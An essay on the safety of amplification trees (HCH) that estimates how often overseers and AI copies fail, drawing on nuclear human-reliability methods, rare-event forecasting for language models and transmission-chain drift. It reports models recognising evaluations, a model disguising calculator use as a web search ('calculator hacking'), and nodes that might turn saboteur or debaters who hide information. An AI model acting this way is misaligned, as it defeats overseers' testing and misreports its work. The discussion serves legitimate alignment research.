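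Stable arguments seem realistic for a question like whether most studies support a drug, but much less so for a mathematical proof, which a single wrong step invalidates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that computers could check the proofs and debate could handle the rest. They say the remaining problems include systematic human error and the possibility that debaters hide information in their subclaims.

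### Whether the overseer knows how to check

The nodes of an amplification tree do what the overseer would do, and no built-in rule makes them review transcripts or hold debates. They check one another only if the overseer thinks of it, and the checks help only if the overseer does them well. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this defeats much of the optimism about HCH.

He was answering a commenter who thought that comparing HCH to a dysfunctional bureaucracy missed the point. Bureaucracies have to be efficient, and their members want different things. HCH has neither problem, so it could spend over 99 percent of its effort on robustness. Like science, it could set many teams to work on the same question and have others criticize the results. The commenter thought such a system might be slow, but saw no strong reason to expect it to give wrong answers rather than report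 that the question was too hard.

Wentworth, who had worked in organizations that were trying to grow, replied that most people in real bureaucracies mean well too. He blamed their failures on a shortage of good ways to divide problems. People rarely find new ones, and without background knowledge they can't tell who has done a good job. More copies don't help, because an overseer who can't distinguish a real expert from a prestigious fake probably can't tell who can, and every copy has the same difficulty.

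The overseer could ask copies which checks are necessary, but then something has to ensure their list is complete. Someone watching the tree at work wouldn't notice an omission unless they already knew what to look for. Wentworth concluded that anyone relying on the overseer to take precautions should list them all in advance.

The commenter answered that if people could write such a list, they would hardly need a human in the system. A hand-picked team could pass the original question unchanged to several groups, instead of relying on a single way of dividing it, and could keep asking whether anyone had misunderstood. The commenter was "pretty confident" that such a team would find the necessary precautions, and doubted that anyone relying on humans could honestly claim more. But this defence applies best to the unlimited tree, and the commenter agreed that it is harder to make for the trained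 version, which can't use such elaborate structures.

Wentworth's objection is strongest for nodes misled by a question. An overseer needs little expertise to catch a nonsensical reply or an obvious saboteur, but may lack the knowledge to notice a subtle mistake in an unfamiliar subject.

Some human groups avoid disasters for a long time. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that catastrophes are unavoidable in any sufficiently complex system. Partly in response, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied how nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and electricity grids avoid accidents. According to Dietterich's summary, these *high-reliability organizations* assume that there are kinds of failure they haven't seen yet, investigate near misses, and treat a long run without failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough.

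An overseer could adopt that attitude, but the other habits fit a tree less well. These organizations hire people with different backgrounds so that someone will see an event differently, but every node in a tree is the same person. No node understands the whole operation, whereas these organizations always have a small group that does. Their teams also practise dealing with surprises, while every node starts fresh. When they find an anomaly, they spread the news through the whole organization in the hope of reaching someone who understands it. In a tree, the news goes only to whoever asked the question.

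Designers could add some of this, for instance by using a varied team as the overseer or by sending reports of strange questions to a central group. But one of the most important habits of high-reliability organizations, letting anyone raise an alarm and stop the work, is hard to copy at this scale. If every node in the standard tree could do that, and each raised a false alarm only once in a billion questions, there would be a 67 percent chance that a false alarm would stop the tree.

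The organizations in these studies could also learn from disasters that everyone could see. The US Navy adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone on board. A subtly wrong answer from a tree may provide no such warning.

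## How often a careful person fails on a single question

The standard tree could contain millions of failures or none, depending on the per-question failure rate, p. Nobody has measured p for a person answering the questions in an amplification tree. Engineers have estimated for decades how often operators make mistakes in nuclear plants, Christiano has guessed how often people like himself fail, and AI developers have recently got better at estimating how often their models misbehave. These estimates differ by a factor of millions, mostly because they measure different things.

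A person's failure rate depends on the questions they are asked. The same overseer might fail once in a million questions about car prices and once in a thousand about tax law. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes this point about AI systems. It defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure, when the tasks are drawn at random from a particular user's mix. For N questions with failure rate p, this probability is (1 − p)^N, as in the counting argument. Because p depends on the mix of questions, a value from one setting can't simply be used in another.

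### Mistakes in nuclear control rooms

Human reliability analysis estimates the chance that a person will get a particular task wrong, such as opening a valve after an alarm. Analysts combine these estimates with the failure rates of pumps and other equipment to work out how likely an accident is. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) sets out the best-known method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). THERP works with small steps, such as pressing a button or turning a switch.

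SPAR-H is a simpler method that analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, explain it roughly like this:

1. Decide whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from interpreting a confusing set of readings to simply deciding to act.
2. Start with a standard error rate for each part. For a simple action under normal conditions, the rate is 0.001.
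3. Multiply each rate by adjustment factors for eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, training, procedures, equipment design, fitness for duty and the way the plant organizes work.
4. Combine the two parts, and adjust the result if an earlier error makes this one more likely.
5. Check that the final number isn't implausibly low.

Nearly every task requires both thinking and acting. If a person gets the thinking wrong once in 100 tries and the action wrong once in 1,000, the chance of at least one error is 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001, or about 1.1 percent.

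The adjustment factors can be large. Boring and Blackman describe typical levels of normal, degraded and severely degraded performance for each condition, and some conditions also have a level for better performance than normal. Several bad conditions together could push the product above 1, which is impossible for a probability. If h is the standard rate and M is the product of the factors, analysts then use

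hM / (h(M − 1) + 1)

instead of hM. With a standard rate of 0.001 and a combined factor of 2,000, plain multiplication would give 2, while this formula gives 0.67.

Stress is the most interesting condition for an amplification tree. A little stress can help people stay focused, but most people perform drastically worse under extreme stress, which can come from a sudden and lasting threat to their life or professional standing. A copy pricing a timing belt works under normal conditions, but a copy who has just read one of Udell's credible threats might not. An adjustment factor for stress only describes how many more errors a frightened person makes while still trying to do the job.

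### The lowest error rate an analyst should claim

Whaley and colleagues expect error rates between 0.1 and 10⁻⁴ for tasks that follow a plant upset. They suggest that analysts never claim a rate below 10⁻⁵ for a single error. To illustrate why, they put the rate of death from heart attacks among men in their forties at about one in a million per hour. An analyst who calculates that an operator will err only once in a million times has therefore left out a cause of failure about as likely as all the causes in the calculation combined.

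One in a million per hour comes to nearly 1 percent a year, which looks too high, but the argument also works with a lower figure. As the calculated probability shrinks, more far-fetched causes start to matter, and no analyst can list them all. Even with plenty of time, a person can make a mistake that prevents them from correcting it later. The operators at Three Mile Island had many hours and still made mistakes. According to Whaley and colleagues, the evidence supports rates near one in a million only for highly practised, repetitive work, such as taking weapons apart.

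A simulated copy can't die of a heart attack, and if one did, the missing answer would be easy to notice. The rest of the argument still applies to the tree. Someone who puts p at 10⁻¹² is claiming that the combined probability of all the causes of failure nobody has thought of is less than one in a trillion.

For ordinary mistakes, however, the tree doesn't need such a low rate. A person who errs once in 10,000 questions, at the better end of the range for plant operators, would make about 110,000 mistakes in the standard tree, but a vote among five independent copies would probably correct them all. (Analysts are wary of treating human errors as independent, because one mistaken idea can cause several.)

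Nuclear engineers have found errors of judgment harder to estimate. In *INTENT*, Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (1992) write that risk assessments ordinarily leave out "decisionbased errors" because such errors are hard to imagine in advance and analysts had no way to estimate them from existing data. They developed INTENT to provide those estimates. The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, estimates the chance of failure in detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, carrying out the decision and coordinating with other teams. The data behind the IDHEAS methods, which the NRC published in a separate report, come from plants, simulators, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgment.

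An operator who confidently follows the wrong plan is more like a misled node than an operator who presses the wrong button is, but neither is like a node that has stopped cooperating. Human reliability analysts assume that operators want to keep the plant safe, and they leave sabotage to security specialists. We can therefore learn almost nothing from this field's rates of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ about how often a careful person would turn against the project.

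### One day in a million

Christiano's figure of "one in every million days" is the closest thing to an estimate of how often a good overseer might stop cooperating by chance. He chose it to illustrate an argument, and hoped that combining several copies could reduce the rate to one day in a billion.

The failure rate per question depends on how long each copy works. If every node spends a full day on its question, the standard tree would contain about 1,100 such failures. If every node spends fifteen minutes of an eight-hour working day, the chance of failure falls to one in 32 million per question, and the tree would contain about 35.

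Nobody could confirm a figure like this from their own life. Suppose a person has gone n days without a failure. If the true rate per day is p, a clean record of this length has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call 3/n the upper limit on p with 95 percent confidence, because if p were any higher, a record of n days without a failure would have had less than a 5 percent chance. Forty years contain about 10,000 working days, so a spotless career of that length rules out rates above about 3 in 10,000 days, which is 300 times Christiano's figure. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take spotless records from 300 comparable people.

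### Searching 100 million questions

Christiano guessed that 10⁸ random questions would contain none that cause a failure, though 10³⁰ might. This guess is more credible because he also described how to test it. The overseer he had in mind was a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher whose colleagues had explained every danger they could think of.

A person who comes up with one question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year. Ten people produce 2 million a year, so they would need 50 years to reach 10⁸. But Christiano suspected that selecting questions a little deliberately would find attacks at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. If the factor is 100, a million selected questions are equivalent to 10⁸ random ones, and ten people could produce them in six months. He would have been surprised if they found an attack, and he expected that developers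 could strengthen the overseer against any they did find.

The result would still be too weak to show that the standard tree is safe. With no failures in 10⁸ questions, the upper limit on p is 3 × 10⁻⁸, which allows about 33 failures in a tree of 1.1 billion questions, though the true number might be zero. To show that the chance of any failure in the tree is below 1 percent, testers would need about 3.3 × 10¹¹ questions without a failure. That is roughly 300 times as many as the tree contains, so answering all the tree's questions by hand would take less human time than the test.

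Direct testing is much more useful for chance failures. Ten people could answer 2 million questions in a year, and if none of their answers failed, that would rule out failure rates above one in 670,000. A rate that low is enough for a vote among three independent copies to protect the standard tree.

The rates so far compare as follows:

| What fails | Rate | Number in the standard tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
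| An operator's response after an upset (Whaley and colleagues) | 0.1 to 10⁻⁴ | 110 million to 110,000 |
| A simple action under normal conditions (Whaley and colleagues) | 10⁻³ | 1.1 million |
| Any single task, at the lowest rate to claim (Whaley and colleagues) | 10⁻⁵ | 11,000 |
| Cooperation, by chance, at one day per question (Christiano) | 10⁻⁶ | 1,100 |
| Cooperation, after 10⁸ questions without a failure | below 3 × 10⁻⁸ | up to 33 |

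Even the last row holds only if the tree's questions come from the same source as the test questions. Christiano's measure of complexity gives a rough idea of how much a different source could matter. If the tree's distribution of questions has a complexity of k bits, the tree asks each question at most 2ᵏ times as often as the random process does, so its failure rate is at most 2ᵏ times as high. At ten bits, the limit of 3 × 10⁻⁸ rises to 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the 33 possible failures become 34,000.

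### What a clean test can miss

The upper limit on p depends on how many of the failures the judges notice. If they notice only half, the limit doubles. Judges can easily spot a node that refuses to work or writes threats, but they may miss one that has accepted a subtly bad argument, especially if they find the argument persuasive too. If they miss all the subtle failures, the test puts no limit on how common those failures are.

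People may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Tests can be easy for a language model to recognize. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to tell real ChatGPT conversations from standard evaluations. It classified at least 98.9 percent of the evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of the real conversations. Christiano suggested mixing the search for attacks with ordinary training data collection, which should make tests harder for the overseer to recognize.

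The main experiment by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI is probably the best check so far of whether rates measured in a test hold up in real use. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies as their forecast of the new model's rate after release. Over 60 comparisons, forecasts and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

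The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between the test system and the real one. Without those differences, their largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Similarly, people who answer test questions in an office might fail at quite different rates from copies who work through pointers and have no memory of the previous question.

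A simulation of this kind provides little information about the failure rates that matter for the standard tree. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a million simulated ones. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10 percent.

### Getting more from each test question

Testers can measure how often a rare failure happens with fewer questions if they concentrate on the questions most likely to cause it and then correct the estimate for that choice. This is the careful version of Christiano's "selection". Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried it in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, using school mathematics problems whose names and numbers could be changed. Measuring a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ to within about 10⁻⁶ would normally take 10 million questions. But the mistakes were spread very unevenly. In a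 problem about juggling golf balls, one small OpenAI model made about 82 percent of its mistakes when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

Their program starts with random versions of a problem, finds which numbers are associated with mistakes, and uses those numbers more often in the next round. To calculate the failure rate, it divides every mistake by the ratio of how often it tested that version to how often ordinary sampling would have. If it tested a version 50 times as often, a mistake on it counts as 1/50 of a mistake. In the best case, this method cut the number of model runs needed by a factor of 156.

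The correction requires knowing how often each question would come up without the selection. Kim and colleagues knew this because they had written the templates. A team looking for messages that might corrupt an overseer wouldn't know whether it had made such messages ten times or a million times as common, so it couldn't turn its findings into a value for p. Christiano's factor of 10 to 1,000 is a guess at how many times as common the search makes them.

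In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate in steps how often a model fails by writing far too much or repeating itself endlessly. They find the prompts that produce the longest answers, look near those for prompts that produce still longer ones, and repeat. The probability of an extreme answer is the product of the probabilities at each step. Six steps with a probability of 1/10 each give one in a million, although no single step is rare. They needed as few as 200 test runs.

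This works when a failure comes in degrees. An answer can be twice as long as it should be before it is a hundred times as long, and a person might become somewhat evasive before they lie. If a message turns a fully cooperative person into a saboteur in one step, there are no intermediate steps to follow. The estimates also changed a lot with the distribution of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates for actual use.

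### Forecasting failures from near misses

A model that gives a good answer may have come close to giving a bad one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that don't occur in testing. They estimate how likely each question is to produce a bad answer, either by asking the question many times or by reading the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. This likelihood, called the elicitation probability, is f(q), the chance that a copy fails on question q.

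Let Q(n) be the value of f(q) that only one question in n exceeds. A result from extreme value theory, the mathematics of record floods and similar events, suggests that for large n

−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ,

where C and k are positive constants. Jones and colleagues estimate them from the ten test questions with the highest f(q). Under this formula, every tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies the logarithm of the worst probability by the same factor.

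Suppose the worst question in 100 makes one copy in a million fail, and the worst in 1,000 makes one in 10,000 fail. The logarithm to base 10 has gone from −6 to −4, so the factor is 2/3. The formula then predicts:

| Number of questions | Failure probability on the worst one |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in a million (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
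| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 45% |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see no failures. But the tester could still use the near misses to expect that, among a billion questions, there is one on which almost half of all copies fail.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the worst probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. They also forecast how many questions would have an f(q) above some threshold, such as 50 percent, when no test question had reached it. This number matters most for failure inputs, because voting can't help once most copies fail. For the dangerous information requests, these forecasts were off by an average factor of six or seven, while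 a simpler statistical method was off by a factor of thousands.

The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions, and the new questions always came from the same distribution as the test questions. Going from 1,000 test questions to the standard tree is a millionfold increase. With only ten data points, a small error in the slope of the line would cause a large error in the forecast.

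Later work has made the individual probabilities easier to measure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) change a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another way to get precise estimates, which could also be used in forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues.

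Angell and colleagues also found that low but nonzero failure probabilities are common. When they put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and took its single most likely answer to each, 1.6 percent of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one. Harmless rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. A tester who tries one wording of each question may therefore misjudge the risk in a tree, where nodes write their questions afresh every time.

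### From a model's failures to a person's

None of these methods works on an actual person, because to measure a failure rate of one in 10,000 on a question, a tester would have to ask it tens of thousands of times and erase the person's memory after each answer. A model trained to imitate that person can easily be tested this way. In practice, the tree would consist of copies of such a model, so the model's failure rate is also the one that matters.

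The model's failure rate may be higher or lower than the person's, since the model may make new kinds of errors or fail to reproduce the person's rare lapses. A low rate for the model would be encouraging for a system built from it, but wouldn't show whether HCH, which uses perfect copies of the person, is safe.

It is also unclear whether near misses would reveal the most dangerous questions. The forecasts assume a fairly smooth progression from questions that almost never cause failure to questions that often do. That seems reasonable for refusals that sometimes give way under pressure. A credible threat of the kind Udell fears might instead have no effect on anyone until the proof is complete, and then have the same effect on every copy. If f(q) is practically 0 for all but a few isolated questions, a line through the ten highest values would not predict the exceptions.

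Training might make a model's failures more predictable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) splits each set of training tasks into a small group for making a forecast and a larger group for checking it, and trains an AI agent so that the forecast of its worst case is accurate. Developers could train an imitator in a similar way, but they would then have to check that it still answered like the overseer and that its worst failures had become predictable on unfamiliar tasks.

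Developers could use a smaller tree to check how reliable these forecasts are. A tree with six levels below the root instead of nine has 1.1 million questions, a thousandth as many as the standard tree. Developers could run it with the imitator at every node and save every question. They would put a random 10,000 of the questions to many fresh copies, measure f(q) for each question, and forecast how many of the full 1.1 million make most copies fail. Then they would test the remaining questions and compare the actual number with the forecast.

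Ten people spending 30 seconds on each answer could judge one answer to every question in about seven months. Software would have to grade the repeated answers, with people checking a sample. The developers should also slip in some answers they know are bad, to measure what fraction the judges and the software miss.

If the count matched the forecast, reaching the standard tree would mean extending the same line by another factor of a thousand, about the largest extrapolation that Jones and colleagues have tried. That could narrow p to within about a factor of ten for questions like those in the smaller tree. If the developers found no failures and no near misses, they could rule out only rates above about 3 in a million. If they found even one question that every copy failed, with no near misses to predict it, they would have good reason to distrust a reassuring forecast for the larger tree.

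## Whether questions deep in a tree still resemble ordinary ones

A forecast based on a smaller tree assumes that the questions in three more levels will be of the same kind. Trusting an overseer because of a good record on ordinary questions assumes even more, since the questions at every level of the tree might differ from ordinary ones. Even if each split made questions only slightly more dangerous, the effect could be large after nine splits.

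### A small change at every level

Let p₀ be the failure rate at the root, and suppose that each level down multiplies it by the same number r, the *depth factor*. The overseer then fails on a question d levels below the root with probability p₀rᵈ. The standard tree has 10ᵈ questions on that level, so it should contain p₀(10r)ᵈ failures there, and the whole tree should contain

p₀ × (1 + 10r + (10r)² + … + (10r)⁹).

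If the overseer fails on one root question in a billion, this gives:

| Depth factor (r) | Failure rate on the bottom level | Expected failures in the standard tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 in 51,000 | about 20,000 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 26 million | 41 |
| 1 | 1 in a billion | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 512 billion | 0.0024 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |

Most of the failures are on the bottom level unless r is close to 1/10 or lower. The bottom level accounts for 90 percent of them when r is 1 and 80 percent when r is 0.5. When r is exactly 1/10, each level has ten times as many questions as the one above and a tenth of the failure rate, so all levels contribute equally. Below 1/10, even an infinitely deep tree would have few failures. If r were 1/20, for example, the expected number of failures would not exceed 2p₀.

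The depth factor r also determines how dangerous it is to deepen the tree. Adding three levels multiplies the expected failures by about 125 if r is 0.5, by 1,000 if r is 1, and by 27,000 if r is 3.

In a real tree, r would probably change from level to level. Suppose the failure rate triples on each of the first three levels, as questions lose their context, and then halves on each of the other six, as questions become trivial. The tree would contain about 0.5 expected failures, fewer than if the rate had stayed constant. The middle levels, where the rate is highest, add little to this total because they contain so few questions.

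### Familiar fragments and questions nobody has met

There are good reasons to expect r to be below 1. Splitting a question removes detail, and an argument needs detail to persuade. Whether to repair a car is a question with many parts, but one part might be the price of a timing belt, and people answer questions like that every day. Similarly, under Christiano's measure of complexity, a subquestion that could have come from many different questions counts as simpler than any of them.

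But splitting also removes the context that shows a person what a question is for. In meta-execution, a person at a node may have to decide whether [x] satisfies property [y], and no one has years of experience with such questions. Someone deep in the tree sees only the message, so they can't notice that a request is odd because of who is asking or because it doesn't fit the rest of the project, as a person at work may.

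Half of the draws in Christiano's random process are subquestions of other questions, so an unusual-looking question full of brackets can count as very simple just because it comes up often in trees. An overseer's failure rate on questions from that process would be much better evidence about the tree than their record in an ordinary job.

The depth factor r may also differ between kinds of failure. A short fragment has little room for an argument that could persuade someone to become a saboteur, but it is easy to misunderstand. So r could be below 1 for loss of cooperation and above 1 for ordinary mistakes.

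### People answering fragments

Ought ran the most direct tests of whether people can work on such fragments. Ought (2018) describes seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. In six of them, participants split up reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Each participant saw one part of the tree at a time and usually had 90 seconds for it.

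Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so it finished only a few. Ought decided that the time limit made people frantic and that it would be better to limit how much they could read and write, for example to 400 characters. To save time, Ought also planned to let people who knew the full background answer the less informative subquestions directly.

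Ought was confident that the participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and time. It also thought the sessions probably hadn't reached the hard part. To train AI, it eventually wanted to split questions much more finely, in ways that would look more like algorithms for handling concepts. The sessions tested fairly ordinary subquestions, so Ought learned little from them about the strange ones.

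In another experiment, Relay, programmers worked in sequence on mathematical programming problems from Project Euler. Each had ten minutes before passing their notes and code to someone new. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts on 40 problems and solved four. In one chain of 41 players, a single wrong line of code remained to the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes.

One player recalled opening ten pages of notes and spending the whole ten minutes reading them. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear, self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. That task is familiar even to someone who knows nothing about the puzzle, so a well-written question can still be ordinary when context is lost. But Ought had trouble judging how much harm the handovers did, because some players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone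 either.

Splitting questions well doesn't seem to come naturally. Ought had expected people playing a competitive version of the task to discover good strategies as they tried to win. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), the players developed some interesting habits, but Ought concluded that having people compete wasn't the most effective way to find strategies. A hand-picked overseer would probably also need training in writing subquestions.

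The most detailed results come from an experiment on Roger Ebert's film reviews. Ought (2020) had an expert read a whole review and write a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotes, and a second expert added quotes that might undermine it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, without the full review, and estimated how likely that step was to be right. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

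Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, with 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim were right 55 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 65 percent when they also saw quotes, and to 69 percent when the argument had subclaims as well. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the scoring rule for each depth after seeing the data. Ought also said that the results don't show whether the last two accuracy rates really differ.

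The mistakes show how context gets lost. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers, but the critic meant immature adults. The rest of the review made this fairly clear, for instance by mentioning that one was a college graduate. But it was hard to find a short quote to correct the impression, so a judge could reason well from the quotes and still get the answer wrong.

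In another case, the subclaims established that a film made political statements, that it was banned in China and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading anyway. Judges accepted the conclusion that the reviewer was glad that its political statement was spreading, without noticing that no subclaim gave the reason the reviewer was glad. The reviewer actually admired the film's artistic treatment of history.

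Under one fixed scoring rule, the method accepted nine false claims. In eight of them, judges had overlooked missing evidence of this kind. The method also rejected 12 true claims, six of which had ambiguous or indirect evidence, such as a passage that only implies a film is good.

These results make it plausible that r is above 1 for ordinary mistakes, at least on the first few levels and with inexperienced people. They don't measure r, because Ought compared whole arguments of different depths rather than the failure rates of successive levels within a tree. They also don't show whether a fragment could make someone stop cooperating.

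Ought didn't take the experiments any deeper. According to *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*, it ended them in late 2019 and went on to build forecasting software. In a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), Wei Dai wrote that the results didn't seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had talked about.

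### Patterns that repair themselves

Two levels are too few to show where questions end up after many handovers. The commenter who suggested that Udell think about attractors had already worked out the idea in an essay on HCH, which defines an attractor as a small set of messages such that anyone who receives one writes another from the same set. For example, if very sad questions always led the overseer to write very sad subquestions, very sad text would be an attractor.

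Every tree that finishes has to reach an attractor in which nobody asks anything further. Some patterns would prevent this. For example, a copy asked about malaria vaccines might ask about malaria drugs, and a copy asked about the drugs might ask about the vaccines. Other patterns can spread through many levels and still let the tree finish. For example, sad questions can make people sad without making them ask subquestions forever.

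Patterns in the answers are harder to analyse. A node that reads a sad answer also has its own question, and if that question is about car prices, the node will probably reply with a price. The essay therefore considers *probable attractors*, patterns that usually survive a handover. If a pattern has a 90 percent chance of surviving each handover, it has a 39 percent chance of surviving nine. At 99 percent per handover, the chance of surviving nine rises to 91 percent.

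The commenter preferred this picture to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to fool an image classifier. Those are almost impossible to eliminate but rarely matter unless a powerful adversary is looking for them. An unhelpful attractor needs no adversary, because the copies restore the pattern when one of them passes it on slightly wrong. But it may be easier to remove, since a change to the system, such as new instructions for the overseer, might break the pattern.

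Attractors change the calculation of r, because a question that has reached one stops getting stranger. Suppose that the failure rate is one in a billion for most questions but one in a million inside some attractor, and that 1 percent of the remaining questions fall into it at each level. After nine levels, nearly 9 percent of the questions are in the attractor, and the expected number of failures in the standard tree is about 96 instead of 1.1. A test on root questions would not detect this increase. The failures would also be clumped, because once a question falls into the attractor, every question below it is in the attractor too.

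The essay leaves open that some attractors are good. Good reasoning might be one, if careful answers encourage more careful answers, but the author doubted that every question would end up in a single attractor of this kind. On philosophical problems, every copy starts with the same habits of thought. The author expected that an overseer who searched widely for arguments that might change their mind would mostly find attractors.

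A commenter on the essay objected that if faithful copies of careful researchers would drift into something strange, the researchers themselves probably would too. The author replied that people pass much more on to their future selves than fits in a message, and that a tree of copies is a psychological "monoculture". The commenter suggested putting a whole research community inside the tree and giving each copy long enough to learn the earlier results. This would remove much of the difference but would require nodes to read far more than meta-execution allows.

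### Chains of people

Psychologists study this kind of drift with transmission chains, in which each person learns from what the previous person produced. In one experiment, 288 psychology students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette saw horizontal bars of different lengths and predicted the height of a matching vertical bar. The first student in each chain practised on 50 examples. Depending on the chain, the height rose with the length, fell with it, followed a U-shape or had no pattern. That student's answers in a final test became the next student's practice examples.

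There were 32 chains of nine students each. In 28 of them, the students ended up with the rule that longer bars go with taller ones, which earlier experiments had shown people expect by default. The rule the first student had practised made little difference. Three chains settled on the opposite rule, and one didn't settle.

A simple model predicts this. Suppose that every learner starts with the same probability p(h) for each hypothesis h. After seeing data d, the learner picks a hypothesis with probability p(h | d), then produces new data according to it. If one learner's hypothesis has the distribution p(h), the next learner's has the distribution

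Σ p(h | d) × p(d) = p(h),

where the sum is over all possible data. The distribution therefore no longer changes once it matches the learners' starting beliefs. Under fairly general conditions, every chain approaches this point, and what the first learner saw eventually has no influence. Other outcomes are possible if people don't choose hypotheses in this way.

The loss can be very fast. Suppose every copy of the overseer believes that nine in ten breakdowns like this one come from the gearbox and the rest from the engine. The first copy knows that the engine is at fault and passes on a hint that points to the right part four times in five. The next copy weighs the hint against its starting belief, picks a part and passes on a hint of its own. If all of them follow the model, the chance that a copy picks the engine is 25 percent after one handover, 13 percent after two and about 10 percent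 after three, which is roughly what it would be with no hint.

Questions that drift towards what the overseer expects should become more familiar to the overseer, which is mildly reassuring about failure inputs because it would tend to lower r. But the drift would also make the tree less accurate, because the tree would lose the facts that the overseer finds surprising. The experiment measured neither kind of failure, and its students had much less to work with than nodes do. They didn't know that anyone would learn from their answers, whereas a node writes a subquestion on purpose and can compare the reply with its own question.

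### Chains of language models

Language models drift too, and they may be closer to the copies in a practical tree. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of 50 model calls, where each call received only the previous output. They ran five chains for each combination of six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions (rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it), for a total of 1,800 chains.

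They measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became. To find an attractor, they fitted a straight line

final value = I + s × starting value.

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process brings every text closer to the value I/(1 − s). Perez and colleagues call 1 − s the strength of the attractor. Suppose a chain turns a text with difficulty x into one with difficulty 6 + 0.4x, so I is 6 and s is 0.4. A text that starts at 15 comes out at 12, and further chains bring it to 10.8, then 10.3, and closer and closer to 10. A text that starts at 5 also approaches 10.

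By this definition, every combination of model, task and property had an attractor. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell almost to zero. Less of the original text survived when the models had more freedom to change it. The attractors were weakest when the models had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, and strongest when they only had to continue it.

When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but Llama3-8B's was much less toxic after nine. Someone testing the two models as possible overseers on a single answer would have judged the wrong one safer for a nine-step chain, which is as long as the path from the root of the standard tree to the bottom.

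Anthropic reported a more dramatic example in May 2025. When it let two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talk without a task, nearly all the conversations turned to consciousness, and many ended in gratitude and spiritual language. Something similar happened when the copies had a task, but much less often. This agrees with what Perez and colleagues found, that attractors are stronger when models have more freedom.

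Splitting a question is probably somewhere between rephrasing a text and taking inspiration from it, because a node has to stay on the subject but can choose what to ask. "What would make this person's life go well?" leaves much more room for drift than "What does a mechanic charge for a timing belt?" The depth factor may therefore depend heavily on the root question, and trees that work on philosophy may be much riskier than trees that work on car repairs. However, none of these chains involved splitting questions. The properties measured, such as tone and length, can also change without affecting how likely a text is to make its reader fail.

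### Measuring failures level by level

The failure rate at each depth of a real tree is still unmeasured. Developers could measure it in trees with six levels below the root by recording the depth of every question. They should sample the same number of questions from each level, because 90 percent of a random sample of all the questions would come from the bottom level.

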